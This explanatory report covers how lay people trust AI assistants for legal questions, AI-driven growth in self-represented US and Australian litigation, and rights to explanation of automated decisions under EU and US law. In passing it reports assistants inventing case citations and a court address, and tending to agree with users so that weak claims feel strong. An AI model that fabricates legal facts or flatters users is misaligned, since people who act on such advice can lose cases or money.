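Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 participants who were not chosen for expertise. The participants solved seven puzzles from a test of whether people question their first thought. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat only 90 cents more expensive.

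In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could ask a version of ChatGPT built into the survey. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People opened it for just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones.

People who worked alone solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with the assistant solved 71% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Both figures include puzzles for which they never opened it. Since it was wrong about half the time, they solved roughly 51% overall, slightly more than people working alone. But they were much more confident, with an average rating of 77% compared with 65%, and those who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

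Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny. The 80% figure probably overstates how often this happened. The assistant's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of first, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Many of those who "followed" the assistant may have reached the same answer without it. The fall from 46% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm because it compares people's results with how they would have done alone.

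Assistants that give legal advice can also make the same mistakes people do, as Beagle+ did on private car sales and GOV.UK Chat did on gifts of property. An assistant that repeats a common mistake may not change anyone's mind, but it can make people more confident in that mistake.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles than people with no time limit but followed wrong answers about as often (72% and 75%).

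The third experiment tested whether payments and feedback would make people more careful. Some of its 450 participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20, and found out after every puzzle whether they had got it right. Those who consulted the assistant rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% without the payments and feedback. They also followed 92% of its right answers instead of 88%, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

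Even with payment and feedback, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers. They solved 64% of the puzzles without the assistant but only 45.5% of those where it was set to be wrong. The experiment always combined payment with feedback, so it can't show which of them helped. That matters because people with legal problems already have plenty at stake but rarely get quick feedback. Someone who follows wrong advice on a benefit claim may find out months later, from a letter that doesn't mention the advice.

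Puzzle answers are in some ways unusually easy to check, because people can test the price of the ball with simple arithmetic but can't work out California's rules on medical deductions by thinking harder. But the experiments may overstate how careless people are, since the puzzles are designed to have tempting wrong answers and getting one wrong has almost no consequences. A tenant who might lose a home would probably try harder, but may not know what to check.

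### Lay people and legal advice

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with a total of 288 lay readers living in the UK. They read answers to 18 real legal questions about traffic, planning and property law. Lawyers had written half of the answers each person saw, and ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, had written the other half. In the first two experiments, readers rated how confident they would feel acting on each answer, from 1 to 9.

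Readers who didn't know who wrote the answers rated ChatGPT's 7.23 on average and the lawyers' 6.74. A second group rated them 7.08 and 6.82. When the researchers labelled each answer with its source, the difference almost disappeared (7.42 and 7.30). In the third experiment, readers could tell the AI's answers from the lawyers' more often than they would have by guessing. So people can sometimes recognise AI writing, but that is a different skill from recognising bad advice.

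Two of the published answers show how hard that can be. One person asked about a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT accepted this name and explained what the section supposedly prohibits. The lawyer worked out that the ticket probably came under section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which concerns something else. Another person had a dispute with the council about a metal fence, and ChatGPT advised them to comply. The lawyer explained that a fence within the height limits normally needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. ChatGPT left out this point, which might win the dispute, and nothing in its wording would warn a lay reader of the omission.

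The experiments measured willingness to act, not whether readers noticed errors, and they tested a model from 2024. Today's models would probably give better answers to both of these people. The lawyers worked unpaid and wrote short replies, one of them was also an author of the paper, and the researchers cut the lawyers' restatements of the facts. A solicitor who met the client might have inspired more confidence. The result is still useful because it shows that the text alone is enough for people to trust an AI's legal advice, without a label or a brand.

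What people do after they get such advice is harder to observe. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, August 2026) collected 153 first-hand accounts on Reddit from people who had used AI for their own legal matters. Only 17.3% mentioned any independent check, such as looking at an official source, asking a professional or trying another model. In 19.6%, the person asked other Reddit users about the AI's advice while there was still time to change course.

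Owens and colleagues infer that people mostly act on the advice because it sounds like it came from a lawyer and reassures them. Their data can't show this because, as they acknowledge, people may check the advice without mentioning it. Someone writing about winning a dispute with a landlord has little reason to mention reading the housing authority's website. The 17.3% is therefore a minimum. Reddit users who write about AI may also check more or less than other people, since they are probably both more enthusiastic about the technology and more aware of its faults. But some people clearly checked too little. One nearly failed to serve court papers on a defendant because the AI had invented the court's address.

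The checks people described also vary in value. In about one account in ten (9.8%), the person mentioned comparing several AI models, and one had made them "argue with each other". Comparing models can expose an error that only one of them makes. It doesn't help when they have all learned the same common mistake or lack the same local rule, and their agreement then makes the error more convincing.

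How much it helps to ask other people depends on where one asks. In the legal forums, 66% of replies discussed the substance of the problem, but posts received an average of 2.5 replies. In the forums about AI tools, posts received an average of 38 replies, but 11% were substantive. Supportive replies outnumbered sceptical ones in the AI forums, while sceptical replies were far more common in the legal forums. Someone who wants a second opinion on a legal letter could easily post it in a forum where many people will see it but few will read it critically.

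A December 2025 survey of 2,002 British adults suggests that most people are inclined to believe what AI chatbots tell them. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports that 69% trusted chatbots at least somewhat for information on legal matters, and 71% for public services. Only 19% and 24% trusted them "very much". On both subjects, people trusted experts, online search, and friends and family more than chatbots, and trusted newspapers and television less.

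These figures probably overstate how much the public trusts chatbots. The participants came from an online panel, and 93% of them had used an AI chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC that Enock and Margetts cite. Regular use was by far the strongest predictor of trust, and the odds of trusting chatbots were at least three times as high among weekly users as among everyone else. The survey doesn't show whether using chatbots leads people to trust them or trusting them leads people to use them.

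Trusting a chatbot "somewhat" on public services is sensible for a tool like GOV.UK Chat, which is right about 90% of the time. It would be worrying only if people trusted bad answers as much as good ones. A survey can't measure whether they do, but in the caseworker experiment even trained people trusted both equally.

### When errors become rare

Suppose someone asks an assistant ten questions a year about rules that affect them. If it is right 80% of the time, they get two wrong answers a year, and some of these will cause trouble that they notice. If it is right 98% of the time, they get one wrong answer every five years. To find it, they would have to check 50 answers, which would take more than eight hours at ten minutes each, and the error may not matter much. Most people would stop checking, which is reasonable for minor questions.

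A more accurate assistant will almost certainly reduce the number of wrong answers that people act on, even if people check its answers less. A person who catches one in five of the 80% assistant's errors still accepts 16 wrong answers in every 100, while a person who never checks the 98% assistant accepts 2. Reduced checking could cancel out that improvement only if people had been catching nine errors in ten before, and nobody in these experiments came close to that.

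The remaining errors will be spread unevenly, however. Assistants do worst on things like denied claims, recent changes in the law and the practices of a local office, so a person with one of those problems may get several wrong answers while everyone else gets none. That person will also find it harder to be believed, because when a chatbot is right for nearly everybody, a relative or clerk who is told it is wrong will reasonably suspect that the person is mistaken instead.

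When errors are rare, people also get less practice in catching them. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to an AI's recommendations during endoscopies seem to have become worse at working without it. Most lay people have no comparable skill in tax or benefits law to lose, but caseworkers and advice workers do, and clients turn to them when a chatbot's answer seems wrong. If these workers check the answer with a similar chatbot, they may confirm the mistake. The Los Angeles experiment couldn't show whether such workers' own knowledge would fade over years of use, because most participants finished in only about half an hour, spending under 40 seconds on each question.

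## What has AI changed for people who go to court without a lawyer?

Court records are a good place to see what happens when people act on an AI assistant's help, because a judge reads what they file and an opponent has a strong reason to look for mistakes in it. By contrast, someone who follows a chatbot's wrong advice about tax may never find out it was wrong. People who conduct a case without a lawyer are called self-represented litigants, or "pro se" litigants in American courts.

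Most of the evidence comes from the US federal courts, which keep detailed data on civil cases. Federal courts are harder for lay people to navigate than state and local courts, which handle over 90% of American civil cases, including evictions.

### A sharp rise after twenty flat years

For about two decades, roughly 11% of federal civil cases had a self-represented party. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million cases, excluding prisoners' cases, and found that the share had reached 16.8% by the 2025 fiscal year. The number of cases with a self-represented party rose from an average of about 23,000 a year to 41,490. The increase came from people filing lawsuits, while the number defending themselves without a lawyer fell slightly.

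Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* covers only plaintiffs, using about 2.8 million filings from 2008 to 2025. Self-represented people brought 11.33% of the cases filed before 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 16.94% of those filed afterwards. In the last quarter of the data they brought 22.3%. Both studies use the same federal database, so their agreement isn't surprising.

After ChatGPT came out, the share of cases filed by people without a lawyer began to rise by about 3 percentage points a year, compared with less than 0.1 points a year before. There was no clear jump at the release, which is what one would expect if people gradually discovered a useful tool. The increase remained after allowing for the pandemic, the type of case and the district. Most of the new plaintiffs don't seem to have switched from using a lawyer. Self-represented plaintiffs filed about 2,270 more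 cases per quarter than before, while cases with lawyers fell by about 1,020. Even if all 1,020 of those cases had been filed without a lawyer instead, they would explain less than half of the increase.

Neither study can show that AI caused any of this, because everyone got access to ChatGPT at once, leaving no comparison group. The circumstantial evidence is fairly strong, though. Shah and Levy found that self-represented filings in 2025 exceeded the highest earlier year in all but six states, which makes a local explanation unlikely. The rise was also concentrated in cases where much of the work is writing down what happened, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and was almost absent from patent and securities cases.

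Individual stories about why more people are suing without a lawyer can mislead. In Vermont, people without lawyers used to bring about 45 cases a year, but in 2024 they brought over 1,100. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (Kim, 2026) describes a Reddit post with instructions for immigration applicants who wanted to sue over delays: draft the papers with Microsoft Copilot, pay a lawyer $150 to polish them and file in Vermont. The post can't explain most of the surge because it dates from December 2024. Shah and Levy's results still hold when Vermont is excluded.

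### Looking for AI in the text

Both studies also checked complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, for AI writing. Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026, through a commercial detector called Pangram. It flagged only one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022, so it seems to rarely flag human-written complaints by mistake. It flagged 1% of complaints in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, the true figure for 2026 could be from about 13% to 24%. An evaluation they cite found that Pangram misses 0.5% to 3.8% of AI-written text.

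The 18% comes from a sample that included complaints by lawyers as well as by self-represented people, so it isn't the share of self-represented people who use AI. That share may well be higher. Lawyers' complaints were probably overrepresented, because lawyers, journalists and researchers upload most of the documents in the public archive the sample came from.

Cohen-Sasson examined 12,842 complaints that all came from self-represented plaintiffs, in civil rights and a mixed group of cases under other federal laws. The method looks for three features that are more common in AI prose:

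- sentences of more uniform length
- more of the words that AI models favour
- a more varied vocabulary

It ranks every complaint on each feature and flags those whose average rank is above the 75th percentile. Some people wrote like that before ChatGPT existed, so the important number is the increase. The flagged share rose by 13.9 percentage points among complaints that people wrote freely and by 4.3 points among those on court forms, which leave less room for AI prose.

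This method is less reliable for judging any single complaint. About 17.5% of the freely written complaints in finished cases were flagged, so if 13.9 percentage points of that is new, perhaps a fifth of the flags are false alarms. Both methods also miss people who ask an assistant for advice and then write the complaint themselves. These people may be learning the most from the assistant.

### More citations, similar results

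The complaints that Cohen-Sasson flagged look more like a lawyer's work, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the others. Courts nevertheless dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others, and 47.8% ended before the defendant had answered, compared with 39.0%. Plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged cases that reached a clear judgment and 8.4% of the rest, but that is about 3 wins out of 47 and 28 out of 333, far too few to show whether AI helps or hurts.

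The gap in dismissals may also arise partly because these figures cover only finished cases. AI use has been growing, so flagged complaints tend to be more recent, and recent cases that have already finished usually ended quickly, often by dismissal. Cohen-Sasson warns that such early endings may be over-represented.

Shah and Levy dealt with this by looking only at cases filed at least 180 days before their data ended, and at what happened in each case's first 180 days. They compared all self-represented cases from before and after AI tools spread, without separating AI-written complaints from others.

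| Self-represented cases resolved within 180 days | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | 60% | 63% |
| Parties settled | 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented party lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented party won | under 1% | under 1% |

The odds of settlement or dismissal have hardly changed, but many more people now bring federal lawsuits without a lawyer. Settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, and dismissals from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. Nobody has measured what the settlements were worth, but if they were worth having, several hundred more people each quarter got something from suing.

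### Are the new cases weaker?

When a complaint takes almost no effort to write, people will bring claims they would once have dropped. These claims are likely to be weaker on average, and a rough calculation suggests that they are, though not hugely. On average over the three years after ChatGPT's release, about three in ten self-represented cases were on top of the old level. If the other seven in ten were still dismissed at the old rate of 60%, the additional cases would need a dismissal rate of about 70% to bring the overall rate to 63%.

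That assumes AI did nothing for the people who would have sued anyway. AI might have helped them present good claims better while also drawing in hopeless claims, and the two effects could cancel out, leaving the averages flat. The data can't show which of these happened.

Cohen-Sasson suggests another reason polish doesn't help much. A federal complaint has to set out facts that make the claim plausible, and citations can't make up for missing facts. A complaint about discrimination at work could cite ten real cases and still fail because it never mentions who said what when the plaintiff lost the job. An assistant doesn't know those facts, and a user who doesn't know they matter won't supply them. Assistants also tend to agree with their users, which could make a weak claim feel like a strong one. Both ideas are Cohen-Sasson's hypotheses, which the study didn't test.

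Most of the new plaintiffs aren't experienced litigants. Among freely written complaints, 79% of the flagged ones came from people who hadn't appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of the rest. The new plaintiffs also don't seem to be mainly the poorest, since the share of self-represented plaintiffs who had the filing fee waived fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. But applying those percentages to the quarterly filings suggests that the number of people with waivers rose from about 1,760 to about 2,300 per quarter.

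Courts and opponents bear much of the extra work. Each self-represented case now produces about 23 docket entries (filings, orders, hearings and so on) in its first 180 days, up from 17, though these cases don't take longer than before. Because there are also more of them, their total entries per court had risen by 158% by mid-2025. Cases with lawyers on both sides also produce more entries, up 23%, so some of the increase is probably due to lawyers using AI too.

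Some judges still prefer AI-drafted filings. Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, told Kim that she gets through AI-drafted motions faster than ones litigants write themselves because she can usually follow the argument, though she has to watch for errors. In Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*, Vera Scanlon, a magistrate judge in New York, also describes better pleadings and more informed responses. But AI doesn't always make a document clearer. In *Federal Court denies leave to file pleading called ‘AI slop’*, Carolino (2026) reports that an Australian judge refused leave to file a pleading in an insurance case because it was repetitive, confusing and hard to follow.

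### An eviction overturned and a claim that couldn't succeed

Lynn White, a tenant in Long Beach, California, fell behind on her rent. A tenants' network helped her at the jury trial over her eviction, but she lost. She then represented herself on appeal, using ChatGPT to identify possible procedural errors by the judge, learn what she could do about them and draft her responses. NBC News reported in October 2025 that she had got the eviction overturned and avoided about $55,000 in penalties and more than $18,000 in overdue rent.

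That is a very large benefit for someone who might otherwise have given up. But this is one case, and it reached the news because it went well. An appeal may also suit an assistant better than a trial does, because the evidence is already in the record and the job is to find legal errors in it and write about them.

Sadnan Khan had a much worse experience in Australia. Khan relied heavily on AI to bring an unfair-dismissal claim against the supermarket ALDI at the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal. But Khan had worked there for less than the six months the law requires for such a claim, and carried on after being warned about its prospects. The commission ordered Khan to pay A$1,230 towards ALDI's costs from after the warning, according to EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026).

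The order punished Khan for continuing, not for using AI, and people pursued hopeless claims long before chatbots. Still, good drafting could not have saved this claim. Khan needed to know a single condition and take it seriously. *FCFCOA denies unlawful termination claim of man who put ‘blind faith’* (Carolino, 2026) reports that a man lost another Australian employment case after trusting an AI "legal expert". The judge found that his reliance on a misleading list of evidence came close to contempt of court.

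Invented citations are the best-known failure. Scanlon recalled a brief that seemed to make sense until she found that it cited cases that didn't exist. TechSpot reports that in January 2026 the federal appeals court in Chicago warned self-represented litigants that accuracy and honesty still matter, after one filing appeared to contain AI-generated errors. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of such cases, but it includes only those that courts have caught, so it can't show how common invented citations are. Of the two filing studies, Cohen-Sasson's counted citations without separating real from invented ones, and Shah and Levy's has left the question for later work.

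Invented cases are among the easier errors for a lay person to catch, because they can search for the case name. It is much harder to notice that a real case doesn't support the argument. Opponents have to check for both errors, and some want to recover the legal costs. One insurer has sued OpenAI over filings that ChatGPT allegedly helped a woman produce.

### Australia's Federal Court

The same trend has appeared in Australia, where the Federal Court assigned judges 861 proceedings brought by self-represented people in the year to June 2026, up 80% from 477 the year before. EconoTimes points out that the court's figures don't link the rise to AI. However, *Federal Court fields major uptick in self-litigated cases* (So, 2026) reports that a court spokesman described a general increase in parties' use of generative AI.

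The court's chief justice gave more detail in a speech, *Litigants in person and the Administration of Justice* (Mortimer, 2026). The court refused to accept documents 143 times in 2024 and 244 times in 2025, mostly because a registrar considered the claim frivolous, vexatious or an abuse of process. Refusals rose 71%, not much more than the 64% rise over the same period in self-represented matters that reached a judge. As in the United States, the extra claims don't look dramatically worse than the old ones.

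Self-represented litigants do take up a lot of time. The court compared 30 cases, half with a self-represented party and half without. In employment cases and in administrative and human rights cases, those with a self-represented party generated about three times as many emails and two to three times as many hearings and orders. Migration cases showed no significant difference. Mortimer wonders whether migrants are deferring to authority or are unable to take part fully, so a smooth case doesn't necessarily mean that the litigant understands it.

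Mortimer also surveyed the court's 58 full-time judges, and about half replied. Of those, 86% said cases with self-represented people took much more time, but 66% said such people can conduct a case in a reasonable and timely way. Frequent and vexatious litigants were 7% of the self-represented people before the court but accounted for 20% of the matters.

The Federal Court's April 2026 practice note recognises that AI could reduce costs and improve access to justice, but parties remain responsible for whatever they file (Neilson, 2026, *Federal Court embraces AI in new practice note*). The Fair Work Commission now goes further and requires people to disclose how they used AI in a document. Witness statements must reflect the witness's own knowledge in their own words. This is a sensible limit, because an assistant can supply the law but not a first-hand account of what the witness saw.

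*Federal Court wants to know what drives unrepresented litigants* (Neilson, 2026) describes a study of a decade of data on why Australians represent themselves. The study may provide better evidence of the causes. Long before ChatGPT, people represented themselves because they struggled to afford or find a lawyer.

### Tenants in Los Angeles

Unlike the people behind the federal surge, who chose to sue, tenants facing eviction have usually been sued, and their greatest danger is doing nothing. In Los Angeles County in 2023, more than half of tenants in eviction cases never filed an answer, and about a third of cases ended in a default judgment, which a landlord can win unopposed. Nearly 92% of landlords had lawyers, compared with about 14% of tenants.

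Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* describes a project with the county's court that aims to change this. A randomised trial is under way, but it tests a redesigned system of eviction notices rather than an AI assistant. The system combines paper notices, text-message reminders and free online access to court documents. The wider project will measure whether tenants take part in their cases and how those cases turn out, but it has reported no results yet.

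The team is also piloting three other tools. One uses AI to help court staff spot legal errors in a default judgment before the court enters it. Another collects information from litigants and directs them to suitable legal help, and the third is an online system for settling disputes. The first could protect even a tenant who has never opened the letter or asked a chatbot about it. The tenant would learn nothing from it, but that hardly matters to someone about to lose a home by default.

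None of these projects will show whether an assistant helps tenants understand their legal position. Adding a short interview would be fairly cheap. Researchers could ask tenants why the landlord is suing, what defence they have and which fact it depends on, then compare the answers of tenants who received the new notices with the answers of those who didn't.

### Winning, settling and being heard

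The result of a case is weak evidence of what the litigant understood. White won, but ChatGPT seems to have found the errors, and we can't tell from the reported outcome whether she could spot a similar error next time. Many people understand a rule and still lose because the facts are against them or they can't prove what happened.

Settlements are even harder to interpret. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, told Kim about a plaintiff who had slipped in a store and wanted $700,000, far more than the case was worth. Goddard asked whether the figure had come from ChatGPT, and the plaintiff mumbled a reply. She then explained the law and suggested a lower amount. If the store had paid something before that conversation, the case would have appeared in the court's data as a successful settlement, even though the plaintiff had no idea what the claim was worth.

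The most encouraging evidence comes from hearings. Self-represented people used to answer timidly when Braswell asked why they wanted a particular piece of evidence, but now they rehearse with a chatbot and answer confidently. Explaining why a document matters is close to the first test of a working understanding, restating the reason in one's own words. This is only one judge's impression, though, and people can be confident and wrong, like the homeowners who misread their insurance policies. A judge could learn more by asking a follow-up question, such as whether the evidence would still matter if the other side admitted the fact it is meant to prove.

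Rehearsing with a chatbot leaves a record that the other side may ask to see, and American courts are split on whether to protect it. Courts in Michigan and Colorado have protected self-represented people's chats. A New York court refused to protect documents that a criminal defendant had made with Claude, partly because the company that runs Claude can disclose users' data. Someone who types a damaging admission into an assistant therefore can't be sure that it will stay private.

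Being heard can also matter to people who lose and can change how they behave. Mortimer quotes a litigant who was frustrated with the court until a judge greeted them by name and had obviously read their submissions. The litigant cried later that day and decided to file only what was necessary, now that somebody was reading it.

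## What does a legal right to an explanation add?

An AI assistant can explain to a pensioner that HMRC takes back the winter fuel payment from anyone whose income is over £35,000, but it can't explain why HMRC believes the pensioner's income was £36,000, because that answer is in HMRC's records. Many decisions are wrong because the correct rule was applied to incorrect facts, and reading about the rule won't reveal the error.

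A right to explanation entitles people to find out how an organisation reached a decision about them, so it can supply information the assistant lacks. European and American law both include versions of this right, but they differ in which decisions they cover and how much the organisation must disclose.

### What the GDPR promises

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, deals with automated decisions mainly in two articles. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person get a human involved, give their own view and contest the decision.

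Article 15 lets people ask what data an organisation holds about them. For automated decisions, paragraph 1(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

The word "explanation" appears in recital 71 of the GDPR but in neither article. Recitals introduce the law and help courts interpret it, but they aren't binding by themselves. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi therefore argued in 2017 that the GDPR created no right to an explanation of individual decisions, only a right to general information about how a system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if people can do something with it, such as contest the decision.

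On the narrow reading, a credit agency could send everyone it gave a low score the same leaflet, which an AI assistant could have written. On the broader reading, the agency has to tell each person what happened in their case. Shortly before the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, judged that opinion had shifted towards the broader reading. The EU's highest court confirmed that reading a year later.

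### A phone contract at €10 a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the court calls CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found that she wasn't creditworthy.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) describes what happened when CK asked why. Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain. The company had given her a score and told her that certain social and demographic data had "equal weighting", and it went to court arguing that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this explanation wasn't enough. But when CK tried to enforce the ruling, the city of Vienna refused, saying the company had done its duty, although the company had given her nothing new since the ruling.

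CK challenged the refusal, and the court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what information she needed. The expert said she needed the data about her that the company had used, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data would get the same value. To let her check this, the company would also have to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

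There was good reason to check, because the information the company gave CK showed very good credit standing, yet it had refused her based on an assessment that she couldn't afford €10 a month. The company doesn't seem to have explained the actual decision to her.

The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". Its main reason was that people can't effectively contest an automated decision if they don't understand why it was made. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. For CK, "actually" means the company must also account for any difference between the real assessment and the one it described to her.

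Sending CK a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, but it left this option for the Austrian court to consider and did not require it for every explanation.

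The Court held that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. It also held that EU law rules out an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

The Court doesn't decide the dispute itself, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), so the case then returned to Vienna. By then, more than five years had passed since the first ruling in CK's favour. The phone contract would have cost her about €640 over that time. Very few people would fight that long over such a sum, and a company that knows this has little reason to give a good explanation to those who ask.

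The Court is surely right that most people can't use a formula by themselves, but CK could ask an AI assistant to turn the formula into a small program, then enter her own data and check whether it returned the score the company had used. If it did, she could change one fact at a time and find every change that would have altered the result, not only the one the company chose to mention. The judgment doesn't stop companies from supplying the formula along with a short explanation, but few will want to.

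The ruling doesn't bind courts in Britain, which has its own version of the GDPR and rewrote its rules on automated decisions in 2025.

### Two refusal letters

An invented case shows how much difference the Court's suggestion could make. A woman has lived in the same flat for nine years and has never missed a bill. A phone company turns her down and writes:

> We cannot offer you this contract because your credit assessment was below our minimum.

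An assistant can explain what a credit assessment is and list common reasons for a low one. It can also tell her about Article 15 and draft a request for her data and an explanation, which is useful because many people have never heard of this right. But it can't tell her why the company refused. If it wrongly guesses that she missed a payment, she may spend weeks searching old bank statements for it.

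Now suppose the letter goes on:

> The assessment used your age, your address and how long you have lived there. Our data shows that you have lived at your current address for four months. If you had lived there for twelve months or more, and everything else were the same, you would have passed.

The assistant can now ask her how long she has lived there. She remembers that the city renumbered the street in the spring, so the database probably treats her as a new arrival. The assistant can draft a short letter asking the company to correct the record and have a person review the decision, with her tenancy agreement as proof. She needs to understand only one fact and one threshold, and she can judge for herself whether the letter makes sense.

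If she really had moved in four months ago, she would learn from the same sentence that disputing the data was pointless and that she might pass in eight months.

The company decides which change such a statement mentions, and it could pick one that is true but useless, such as being ten years older. The sentence about twelve months would also be true if her postcode had lowered her score far more than her time at the address, and she would never find out about the postcode. Neither she nor her assistant could tell whether the company had described the real assessment. CK's case suggests that this is a reasonable worry, and only a regulator or a court can check the letter against the assessment.

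### The AI Act's Article 86

The GDPR right covers decisions that a computer makes alone, but in practice an official or a loan officer often approves what the computer recommends. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice dealt with part of this problem by treating a credit score as itself an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it. The EU's AI Act covers more of the decisions that people make on a computer's recommendation.

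According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. They ask the deployer, the organisation that used the system to make the decision, not the company that built it. The decision must have legal effects or similarly significant effects on them, and they must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

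The right covers only high-risk systems in Annex III of the Act, which lists uses in areas such as employment, education, migration and essential services, including decisions about credit and public benefits. Article 86 leaves out systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply. EU or national law can make further exceptions, and the article doesn't apply where other EU law already gives people the same right. It therefore mainly extends the right to decisions in which a human took part. The Act's introduction, reproduced in law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 171*, describes these decisions as based "mainly" on the AI's output.

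A chatbot such as GOV.UK Chat would fall outside the article even if it operated in the EU, because it explains rules without deciding anybody's case.

Article 86 of the AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it is hard to tell whether it has any effect yet. Most of the Act was due to apply from that date. In July, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. It did not change or postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

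Hardly anyone can use this right, though. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. The amended Article 111(2) is an even bigger obstacle because it exempts operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems that were on the market before that date, which includes every such system in use today, unless the system's design changes significantly afterward.

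It is safer to conclude that the right to an explanation has almost no practical effect before December 2027. Someone who wanted an explanation now could argue that Annex III already lists the systems, that lawmakers would have named Article 86 if they had meant to postpone it, and that the exemption exists to give developers more time, which a benefits office hardly needs to explain its own decision. This is a reasonable argument about what the law should do, but it is hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 111(2).

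Even then, the Article 86 right will take effect slowly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that companies can keep selling new copies of an exempt model while its design stays the same. Public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits agency that keeps an older system unchanged could therefore owe people no explanation under Article 86 until then. People can use the GDPR right in the meantime, because the amended Act does not affect the GDPR.

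The GDPR itself may change. The European Commission published a separate package on data and cybersecurity alongside the AI amendments it proposed in November 2025, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission's text doesn't rewrite Article 15(1)(h) and keeps the right to contest an automated decision. But it would replace Article 22's right not to be subject to such decisions with a list of conditions for making them, and would allow them for a contract even where a human could decide instead.

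The package would also let organisations refuse Article 15 requests from people who abuse that right for purposes other than protecting their data. This shouldn't apply to someone who asks why a computer refused them a contract, since the GDPR itself gives them the right to contest the decision. A company could still claim that the request is abusive, and CK's experience shows how long a weak argument can delay an explanation.

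### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons when they turn someone down. The lender must send an adverse-action notice that either states the main reasons or tells the applicant how to ask for them. The rule applies whether a person or a program made the decision.

The regulation that implements the act requires a lender to give specific reasons, such as a short time in the current job. Writing only that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score, as the phone company did in the first letter, isn't enough. The official commentary on the regulation suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help anyone.

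Under the same commentary, lenders may leave out how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice that lists "length of employment" is therefore enough, even if the applicant can't tell whether they need six more months of employment or six more years. An assistant can do more with such a notice than with the first letter but less than with the second. It can ask whether the lender has the right employment dates, but it can't work out when the applicant should apply again.

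American applicants do have one big advantage over CK, because they get the notice without a lawsuit. If the refusal drew on a credit report, the notice must also name the agency that supplied it, and the applicant can get a free copy and dispute any errors. Checking the report is worthwhile. In a study the Federal Trade Commission reported to Congress in 2012, 1,001 people went through their credit reports with a helper. About one in five found a mistake that an agency corrected after they disputed it, and about one in twenty had a mistake that could have raised what they paid for a loan or insurance. But most applicants who receive a notice check their report without help, if they check it at all.

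### Idaho's disability budgets

In Idaho, Medicaid pays for support that lets about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. A program calculates each person's budget every year. An assessor records the person's needs on a form, and the program starts from a fixed amount and adds or subtracts money for each answer. For one woman in 2011, it started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, among other changes.

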